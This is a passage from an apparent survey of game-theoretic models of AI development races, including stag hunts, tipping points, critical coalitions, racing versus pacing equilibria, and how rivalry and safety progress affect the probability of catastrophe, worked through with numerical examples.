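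Cooper and John (1988) applied the idea to recessions in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*. Each firm may produce little because the others do, although all would be better off if they all produced more. Cooper and John showed that identical players can have several symmetric equilibria, in which everyone makes the same choice, only if their choices are complements over some range. They also showed that if each player benefits from the others' effort, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most effort.

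In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved that games with complements have a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Players who keep adjusting sensibly to one another's past choices end up at or between these two. If the two coincide, the game has only one equilibrium, and the players reach it wherever they start.

### A tipping point for precaution

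Let a racer's precaution be the probability that its own system does not cause a catastrophe. The racer can choose any level between a floor f, which is the least precaution possible, and 1, which is complete safety. If accidents are independent, both racers' systems are harmless with probability s_i·s_j, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − s_i·s_j. Racer i wins with probability 1/2 + k(s_j − s_i), where k measures how much precaution costs in speed. If the winner keeps the prize even after a catastrophe, racer i's payoff is

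u_i = V[1/2 + k(s_j − s_i)] − D(1 − s_i·s_j)

A small increase in racer i's precaution changes this payoff at the rate D·s_j − kV. The cross-effect, D, is positive, so precautions are complements. Racer i's extra precaution helps only if its rival's system has not already caused the catastrophe, and a more careful rival is less likely to cause it.

Suppose k is 0.5, the prize V is 100 and the damage D is 200. If a racer raises its precaution by 0.1, its chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points, which lowers its expected prize by 5. If the rival's precaution is 0.4, the increase also reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4 points, which lowers the racer's expected damage by 8. If the rival's precaution is 0.2, the expected damage falls by only 4. The racer breaks even when the rival's precaution is kV/D, or 0.25 in this example. When the rival is above this tipping point, the racer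 gains from each increase in its own precaution and raises it to 1, but when the rival is below it, the racer lowers its precaution to the floor.

Both extremes are stable if the tipping point lies between the floor and 1, and that happens when

k ≤ D/V ≤ k/f

With a floor of 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 5. At a ratio of 2, a racer whose rival is completely safe gets 50 by being completely safe too and −85 by dropping to the floor. If the rival is at the floor, the racer gets −148 by dropping there too and −175 by being completely safe. A third equilibrium, with both racers at exactly 0.25, is unstable. If either became slightly more careful, the other would want to be completely safe, and if either became slightly less careful, the other would drop to the floor.

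The tipping point falls as the damage grows, reaching 0.125 when the damage is 400. A minimum safety standard set above the tipping point removes the reckless equilibrium, so it could raise precaution well beyond the level it requires.

A floor of 0.1 is an extreme assumption because it means a fully reckless racer causes a catastrophe nine times out of ten. If the floor is 0.9, the upper limit is only 11 percent higher than the lower one. The two-choice game had the same narrow band, for the same reason, when each reckless racer had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

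### Risks that add up, and risks that need two failures

Suppose instead that each racer's lack of precaution adds a fixed amount to the danger, so that the probability of catastrophe is (1 − s_i)/2 + (1 − s_j)/2. Ten more points of precaution then remove 5 points of risk whatever the rival does. With a damage of 200, that reduction is worth 10 and the precaution costs 5, so both racers choose complete safety. With a damage of 80, the reduction is worth only 4, so both choose the minimum. Because the cross-effect is zero, the rival's precaution no longer affects the choice, and there is a single equilibrium whether the damage is above or below the break-even level.

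Independent accidents come close to this additive case when the risks are small. If the risk from each developer is only a few percent, they therefore produce at most a weak stag hunt unless the developers are more strongly connected, for example by shared flaws.

The cross-effect becomes negative if a catastrophe happens only when both systems fail, which might be the case if each developer's defences could stop the other's system from getting out of control. The probability of catastrophe is then (1 − s_i)(1 − s_j). If k = 0.5 and D/V = 2, a racer prefers complete safety only if its rival's precaution is below 0.75. If one racer is completely safe, the other takes the minimum precaution, and each would like the other to be the careful one, as in the game of chicken.

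### Why complementarity is not enough

In the tipping example, precautions are complements: a rival's precaution makes one's own more worthwhile, however small the damage is. But it changes the decision only when the damage is neither too small nor too large. If the damage is less than half the prize, the tipping point is above 1, which no rival can reach, so both racers always go to the floor. If the damage is more than five times the prize and the floor is 0.1, the tipping point is below the floor, so both always choose complete safety.

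Racers may also respond to each other without going to extremes. Suppose both racers choose a precaution level of 0.3 in one equilibrium and 0.9 in another. When the rival's precaution rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a racer's own best level must also rise from 0.3 to 0.9, or the second pair of choices would not be an equilibrium. Two symmetric equilibria therefore cannot exist if a racer always responds to a change by its rival with a change half as large.

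The response is half as large if the catastrophe also destroys the prize and the rest of the tipping example stays the same. The payoff is then

u_i = s_i·s_j·V[1/2 + k(s_j − s_i)] − D(1 − s_i·s_j)

and racer i's best level of precaution, within the permitted range, is

s_i = (1/2 + D/V)/2k + s_j/2

A more careful rival makes a racer more likely to win, so the racer has more to lose in a catastrophe and takes a little more care. Suppose k is 1, the floor is 0.5, the prize is 100 and the damage is 25. Each racer's best level of precaution is then 0.375 plus half its rival's, and the only equilibrium has both at 0.75, where each gets about 17. They would get 50 each if both were completely safe, but neither would stay there, because a racer whose rival is completely safe does best at 0.875.

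Letting racers choose intermediate levels of precaution can also remove one of the two equilibria that exist when they have only two choices. In the two-choice game where only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, both outcomes were stable when D/V was between 3.75 and 15. Now suppose racers can choose any level of precaution from 0.9 to 1, with the same odds and risks at the two ends. Let the prize be 100 and the damage 500. A racer would not abandon all its optional precaution, because its chance of winning would rise by 30 percentage points, worth 30, while the added 8 points of risk would raise expected damage by 40. But it would lower its precaution by 0.01, because that gains 3 and adds only about 0.53 points of risk, or about 2.65 in expected damage.

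The small cut benefits a racer and the large one does not, because cutting corners raises the danger in two ways. The racer's own system becomes more dangerous, and that system becomes more likely to win. For a very small cut, the extra danger from the change in the odds is negligible. Once the rival has made the same cut, the racers are level again, and the next small cut is just as beneficial. Small steps like these take them from complete safety down to the floor whenever the damage is less than 6 times the prize, and up to complete safety when it is more. The wide band has therefore shrunk to a single point, a ratio of 6. A clear line between caution and recklessness, like the one Conitzer suggests the players might agree on, would let them stay cautious at any ratio above 3.75.

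### One laboratory slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each AI laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A smaller share means slower progress and more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them, so a rival's recklessness reduces a laboratory's payoff by the same proportion whatever it chooses. The danger from rivals therefore does not affect which choice is best for the laboratory, and the laboratories' choices affect one another only through the contest for the prize.

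When one laboratory slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose, so a further head start is worth less in proportion to what they already expect, and this gives them a reason to slow down. But in a field of three or more, a better chance of winning also brings a rival nearer to an even contest, where a head start has its greatest effect on the odds. That gives the rival a reason to speed up. Gan compares the prize, Π, with B, the value that a surviving laboratory has whether or not it wins. If N laboratories start at the same speed and one slows down a little, the others slow down too if

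Π/B > N(N − 2)

The condition always holds with two laboratories. With three, it holds only if the prize is worth more than 3 times the value each laboratory has anyway, and with four, more than 8 times. The same kind of restraint can therefore encourage other laboratories to be cautious when the field is small but to speed up when it is larger.

Gan's main example has three laboratories, each putting half of its computing power into capability research, and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. These are illustrative assumptions. Because the prize is exactly 3 times B, a very small restraint by one laboratory has no effect on the others, but a drastic one does. If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three jointly, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent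 if all three made the full cut. The rivals do cut back, but far too little to tip the race. Gan checked numerically that the reported outcomes are equilibria but did not prove that there are no others.

### How many committed racers are enough

A single cautious racer may fail to change the others' minds even when a larger group would succeed. Suppose several racers can each be cautious or reckless. Each reckless racer independently causes a catastrophe with probability h and gains G from its extra speed. For simplicity, G does not depend on how many others are reckless.

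If m of its rivals are reckless, a racer's own recklessness matters to the outcome only when none of them has already caused a catastrophe, which has a probability of (1 − h)^m. Caution is therefore best if

h(1 − h)^m·D ≥ G

Suppose there are five racers, h is 0.3 and D is 6 times G.

| Reckless rivals | Risk avoided by one's own caution | Value of that caution, as a multiple of G | Best choice |
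|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 1.80 | Cautious |
| 1 | 21 points | 1.26 | Cautious |
| 2 | 14.7 points | 0.88 | Reckless |
| 3 | 10.3 points | 0.62 | Reckless |
| 4 | 7.2 points | 0.43 | Reckless |

All five racers being cautious is an equilibrium, and so is all five being reckless. If three racers commit to caution whatever the others do, each of the other two faces at most one reckless rival, so caution is its best choice even if it expects the other to be reckless. If only two commit, each of the remaining three may still face two reckless rivals, so all three staying reckless is still an equilibrium, as is all three becoming cautious.

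Heal and Kunreuther use the term "critical coalition" for a group whose change of behaviour makes everyone else follow. In this example the coalition needs three members. That number depends heavily on the damage. If D is 4 times G, four of the five racers must commit, and if it is 10 times G, one is enough. The number also depends on the size of the field. With D at 6 times G, only the last two racers can be tipped, so a field of ten would need eight committed members.

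With G at 10 and D at 60, each racer gets −39.9 when all five are reckless, and a racer that turned cautious alone would get −45.6. If two committed to caution together and the other three stayed reckless, the cautious pair would get −39.4 each, slightly more than before, and the reckless racers would get −29.4 each. If a third joined the pair, the remaining two would follow, and all five would get 0. The three would then no longer need their commitment, because once everyone is cautious, caution is the best choice for them too.

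These numbers depend on the assumption that G is fixed. In many contests, speed is worth less when more rivals are fast. Suppose a reckless racer's chance of winning is always twice a cautious one's. In a field of five, a racer that is reckless alone raises its chance from 20 to 33.3 percent, but one that joins two reckless rivals raises it only from 14.3 to 25 percent. If the damage is again 6 times what a lone reckless racer gains, caution is the best choice even against two reckless rivals, and a coalition of two is enough.

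### Tipping and cascades among airlines

Heal and Kunreuther's work on interdependent security explains why the membership of such a coalition can matter more than its size. If an airline has a probability p of accepting a bomb among its own bags, m unscreened partners that might each pass one on with probability q, and a loss of L from an explosion, screening its own bags is worth

pL(1 − q)^m

This has the same form as the racers' condition, except that p and q are separate quantities, because the danger an airline faces from its own bags can differ from the danger it creates for others.

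Their two-airline example can be extended to three airlines, with p still at 10 percent and L at 1,000. One airline runs a large hub that passes on a bomb with a probability of 20 percent, and the two small airlines each do so with a probability of 5 percent. Screening costs the hub 92 and each small airline 85. When nobody screens, screening is worth about 90 to the hub and 76 to each small airline, so nobody starts. If one small airline screened anyway, screening would be worth 80 to the other, still less than it costs. But if the hub screens, screening is worth at least 95 to each small airline, so both follow. Screening is then worth 100 to the hub, so it has no reason to stop. A temporary subsidy of 2 to the hub would therefore be enough to get all three airlines to screen, whereas the same subsidy to a small airline would not get any of them to start.

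In a technology race, the corresponding developer is the one whose system is most likely to harm the others. That developer is not necessarily in the lead.

Caution can also spread gradually, as each racer that turns cautious gives another a reason to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade, and in *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006) they connect both tipping and cascades to the theory of games with strategic complements. Suppose the five racers' gains from recklessness are instead 4, 6, 8, 12 and 17, with h still at 0.3 and the damage still at 60. Caution is worth 4.3 when all four rivals are reckless, so the racer with a gain of 4 turns cautious even if no one else does. The next racer then has only three reckless rivals, and caution is worth 6.2 to it, slightly more than its gain of 6. Caution is then worth 8.8 to the third racer, 12.6 to the fourth and 18 to the last, which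 is more than each gains from recklessness, so they turn cautious too.

If the smallest gain were 5 instead of 4, the cascade would not start, and all five could remain reckless indefinitely. Two almost identical groups of developers can therefore behave in opposite ways. A cascade would be hard to predict from the average developer's incentives, because a gap anywhere in the sequence can stop it.

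### When rivals undercut each other's safety

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose how much safety to provide, but in their model the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a team's score as its capability minus its safety level, which lies between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

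If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between the most capable team and the runner-up. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win with a level just below 0.4. It prefers that to losing, which is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. The leader can therefore be no safer than 0.4, the gap divided by enmity, and disaster follows 60 percent of the time. If the gap is at least as large as enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.

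Safety levels in this model are very strong complements. If the runner-up raises its level by a tenth, the leader can raise its own by a tenth and still win. Yet two equally capable teams cannot remain completely safe, because either would win the race by cutting its safety even slightly. They undercut each other until both safety levels reach zero. In the tipping example, a small cut adds only a small chance of winning, so complete safety can last.

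These payoffs allow more than one equilibrium. A runner-up that is going to lose gets the same payoff at any safety level, so it can choose 0 without loss. The leader would then have to drop to 0.2 to stay ahead. Any level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 can be part of an equilibrium. But 0.2 is never worse for the runner-up than 0 and is sometimes better, because at 0 it would be certain to cause a disaster if it won. If teams avoid choices that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative, only the equilibrium with the leader at 0.4 remains. This is unlike a stag hunt, where a racer that is the only one to leave the reckless equilibrium ends up worse off.

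Extra teams make disaster more likely in the model because they narrow the average gap between the two most capable teams. If the capabilities of n teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, that gap is μ/(n + 1). With μ and e both at 0.5, the average probability of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues add that extra teams and greater enmity do the most harm when risk-taking matters more than skill (a low μ).

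In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also take more risks when the field is crowded. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Precautions are therefore complements in this model too, at least in response to such a commitment, and all the firms can end up better off.

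One developer's precaution can make another's more worthwhile even when there is only one equilibrium, for example when each racer matches only half of any change in its rival's precaution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A racer would reason the same way in a prisoner's dilemma or in the reckless equilibrium of a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether the firm would still race if all the others had stopped.

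## Races that unfold over time

In the games so far, each racer chose how careful to be only once. A real developer can slow down for a few months, watch its rivals, and speed up again if they do not slow down too. This makes caution less risky to try. But the value of a slowdown depends on what the rivals do next, so different expectations about how racers will react to each other can support two equilibria in the same race.

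### A frontier and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

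A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profits at the rate

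e^(αA_i − βA_j)

At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs them nothing. A disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

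### Racing and pacing

Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed in every situation. The alternative is pacing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used that word in September 2026 when he called for developers to slow down until safety research could catch up.

Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would give up too much growth and would itself be dangerous. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to stop and wait, which may be now, later or never. The follower has a reason to hurry because a wider gap lengthens the wait and makes the leader less willing to stop.

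Both strategies depend only on the present position (the two capabilities and the threshold). Fudenberg and Koh mainly use Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy must be a best response from every possible position, including those the firms would never reach by following their strategies.

### The deviation behind each cutoff

The danger can grow as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard, written here as λ. It is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is with the actual, changing hazard. If two level firms start on the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth

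- 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] if both race forever
- 1/[r − g(α − β)] if both pace forever

Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard, while pacing along the threshold is slower and completely safe.

Suppose both firms are pacing, and one considers racing forever instead. The worst its rival can do is race too, so the deviation brings at least the value of joint racing. It therefore pays whenever joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, which happens when

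λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits when both firms advance at full speed instead of at speed g. Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level cannot pace along the threshold forever in any Markov perfect equilibrium.

The upper cutoff comes from the opposite deviation, in which a firm slows down although its rival will always race. If the firms are exactly level, this achieves nothing, because the rival sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. But a firm with a small lead controls the frontier until the rival catches up. By advancing only at speed g, it can hold the frontier on the threshold and avoid all danger for a while. This slows the growth of its profits by (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. The slowdown pays, and racing stops being an equilibrium, when

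λ > (1 − g)α

Racing and pacing are both equilibria from the lower cutoff to the upper one, inclusive. Above the upper cutoff, only pacing is an equilibrium. The upper cutoff exists because a strategy has to make sense from every position, not just when the firms are level. If two firms are exactly level and each is certain the other will never slow down, neither has a reason to slow down, however high the hazard. For the same reason, the simple game had no upper cutoff when one reckless racer was enough to create the full risk.

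The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the band is wider when a rival's progress does more harm. This harm lowers the first cutoff by making joint racing less profitable. It doesn't affect the second, because a leader deciding whether to slow down alone suffers from its rival's progress either way.

### The same slowdown with two endings

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. Per unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and joint racing 1/2.9, or 0.3448. Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but both outcomes are equilibria.

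Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the follower races, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces too, slowing is worth about 0.370 to the leader, more than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing too, slowing is worth 0.3396, slightly less than racing immediately. The leader gives up the same lead in both cases, so whether it gains from slowing depends on what the follower does after catching up.

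The same formulas give the values at a lower and a higher effective hazard. Payoffs in the table are per unit of current profit.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Slight leader slows until caught, then both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

At 0.4, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. At 1.2, a slight leader gains by slowing down even though its rival never will, so pessimistic expectations alone cannot keep the race going.

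An equilibrium in pacing strategies does not guarantee that the firms ever pace. If the frontier is already far above the threshold when they adopt these strategies, they race forever. From a less extreme start, the leader may race a little further before it stops. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at speed 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff. The leader starts above the threshold and does best to extend the distance, then pause while the follower catches up. Both firms wait until the threshold reaches them, then advance with it.

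### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. Racing becomes less dangerous because it pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but it also brings less extra growth compared with pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the step before, the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain.

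If safety advances at a speed of 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the main example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.77 and the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.8. The hazard is still below the cutoff, so both equilibria remain. At a speed of 0.7, the effective hazard is about 0.62, which is above the upper cutoff of 0.6, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In that example the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance. If it rose by 4 or less and everything else stayed the same, racing would remain an equilibrium however close g came to 1. As the threshold's speed approaches that of the racers, the distance between the racers and the threshold grows more slowly. The temptation to race and the danger it creates both come from that growing distance, so they shrink in proportion and neither comes to outweigh the other. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that, for this kind of hazard,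 safety progress alone does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

This conclusion depends on the hazard starting from zero at the threshold. If the hazard instead jumped to 0.9 as soon as the frontier crossed the threshold, and stayed there, slower growth in the distance between the two would not reduce it. Racing would then stop being an equilibrium once g passed 0.55. So whether safety research can end a race depends partly on whether systems become dangerous gradually or all at once.

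Patience favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. If r is 2 instead of 3 in the main example, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard, patience affects neither the cutoffs nor the effective hazard.

### The threat of a future race

The firms can also base their behaviour on what happened earlier, for example by adopting the grim trigger from RAND's repeated game, in which both race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains permanent pacing if the firms start level on the threshold and each does at least as well from joint pacing as from joint racing at every capability they will pass through.

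The result requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm would not want to race even if its rival did, so the threat to race would not be credible. With the profit function used above, the condition for pacing reduces to the lower cutoff, so memory does not widen the range of hazards at which permanent pacing is possible. But the result also holds for many other profit functions.

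The threat works so well because each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. If one firm starts to race, its rival does the same almost immediately, so the first firm has no time to build a lead. It would have that time if it could develop a more capable system in private before deploying it, and pacing would then be harder to sustain.

Firms that remember past moves can also cooperate in more dangerous ways. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard is constant and the firms are patient. Each firm does better by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than it would by pacing, but both accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. However, when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, no promise or threat can prevent a race between two firms that start level on the threshold.

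### When the damage drops out of the decision

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater hazard makes racing less attractive. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the damage doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, which creates the suicide region described earlier. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the damage D is 100, and the racer that deploys second gets none of the prize V. Each racer expects damage of 20, whichever one deploys. Leading is worth 0.8V − 20 − 10, and following is worth −20.

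A racer therefore prefers leading to following when the prize V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. The suicide region lies between these two limits. If V is 20, for example, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20. If the damage is 400 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5, so a larger catastrophe widens the region.

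The two models differ in what a racer can achieve by holding back. In the preemption model, when one racer holds back, a rival immediately takes its place, so the danger is unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps the frontier at the threshold and prevents the danger at least until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the danger never arrives.

Waiting has a benefit in the preemption model because the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. If research so far has raised that chance to 80 percent, an equal period of further research would raise it to 96 percent under the model's formula. With V at 20 and D at 100, leading would then be worth 5.2 instead of −14, before any discounting for the delay. Both racers would gain from a joint delay, but the comparison between leading and following does not include that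 gain.

The paper defends this by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which a racer has to plan around its rival's acceleration because it cannot deter it. The argument is sound if the rival is about to deploy whatever happens. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, certainty that the rival will never slow down also sustains the racing equilibrium, and the firms could have paced if they had expected something else. The paper accepts that a racer can go back to weighing the danger against the prize if it has reliable proof that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time.

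The models also differ on whether a limited disaster would slow the race. The preemption paper predicts that it would not, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster could slow the race if it led the firms to raise their estimate of the danger. With the values in the table, raising the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible, but racing would remain an equilibrium until the estimate rose further, to 1.2.

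The damage no longer cancels out if the racers disagree about who is safer. Suppose a racer believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 percent. If D is 100, it thinks that leading reduces everyone's expected damage by 10. This is enough to cover the deployment cost, so it would deploy first for any prize at all. The paper calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the damage, so the racers most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. Both racers may believe their own system is safer, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

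The paper derives two ways to make racers take the damage into account again. In the original example, deployment benefits the two racers taken together only if V is above 62.5, because both suffer the damage. The value at which leading becomes attractive would rise to exactly that level if a racer whose system fails paid a penalty of 200, twice the damage, or if the second racer received 40 percent of the prize. The paper acknowledges that no company or state could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, so the full penalty would be feasible only for smaller disasters.

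A racer that has fallen behind does not always gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks, such as an accidental escalation of a crisis. In contrast to races between highly adversarial states, if the states are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The fear of losing that dominates the preemption model may therefore be much weaker between rivals who could tolerate each other's success.

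### How much rivalry adds to the speed

Gan estimates how much faster rivalry makes AI laboratories move than would be best for them jointly. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, so it cannot react to its rivals along the way.

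In the main example, the three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. The best common rule, which cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, would stretch it to 69 months. That share is enough to finish because the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months in the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

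To explain the gap, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period, to be worthwhile. For the three laboratories jointly, the only loss from a month's delay is that their rewards arrive later, which reduces their present value by 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The delay is therefore worthwhile for them jointly if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

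A laboratory that decides alone requires much more. If it slows down by itself, it removes only its own third of the danger but bears the full cost of its own delay. This triples the requirement to 0.75 points. It also gives its rivals a head start in the contest for the prize. With N laboratories, a discount rate of r, a prize of Π and a value of B that each survivor has anyway, the full requirement is

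Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here κ measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning. In the example it is 7.5 percent a month, so a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest then adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3, which is 33 times what the laboratories would require jointly.

The 7.5 points come from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the neglected danger to others do not explain.

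Its share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on how that share is calculated. The table shows the effects of removing the contest, making each laboratory account for all the danger it creates, or doing both.

| Incentives | Capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as modelled | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
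| Each laboratory counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the laboratories already count all the danger they create, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same gain from speed. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent.

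That average falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Below about 12 percent, discounting and the neglected danger would push the laboratories past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these do not refer specifically to a full-speed race. The conclusion that the contest drives most of the extra risk therefore holds only if the race is very dangerous.

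More safety work does not slow the race in this model. If every laboratory had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the racers would raise their capability research from 50 percent to 75, all that remained. The probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to reduce the risk without slowing the race.

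If all the laboratories published every capability finding immediately, they would choose the joint pace without any rule. None could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. In practice, laboratories publish with delays and keep some research private, which restores some of the competition. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

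A voluntary promise to keep to the joint pace would fail in Gan's model. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 points, far less than the 8.3 points a laboratory requires when it decides alone, so each laboratory would speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. Gan's laboratories fix their speeds for the whole period, so one that breaks the promise faces no response.

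## What rivals can see and whether they trust each other

A firm can return a rival's restraint only if it notices the restraint and believes it will last. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms struggle to coordinate even when they want to.

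### A stop that cannot be undone

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. As in the pacing model, a firm's profits grow at rate α through its own progress and shrink at rate β through its rival's. But here the danger comes only from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped, while they keep earning profits from what they have built.

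Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.25, and the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year. A firm whose rival has stopped gains growth of 0.5 a year by continuing, but risks losing everything at the current hazard rate. It therefore stops when the hazard rate reaches 0.5, after about 2.3 years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race cannot last longer than this in any equilibrium, provided that each firm immediately sees the other stop and it is common knowledge that both are rational.

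The proof works backwards from the case where one firm has stopped and the other reaches the ceiling alone. From that point on, the hazard rate exceeds the growth the remaining firm could gain, so it stops at once. Now suppose both firms are still developing when they reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees that it is alone and stops too, so either firm can end the danger by stopping. A firm that continues can at best hope that its rival's technology stays where it is, and even then it does worse than if it had stopped at the ceiling, so neither firm continues. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

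Past the ceiling, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops, but it might race if it expected its rival to race forever. If both firms had to choose once and for all, without seeing each other's choice, this could be a stag hunt. When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the reckless equilibrium, in which both race, disappears because a firm that stops does not have to guess whether its rival will follow.

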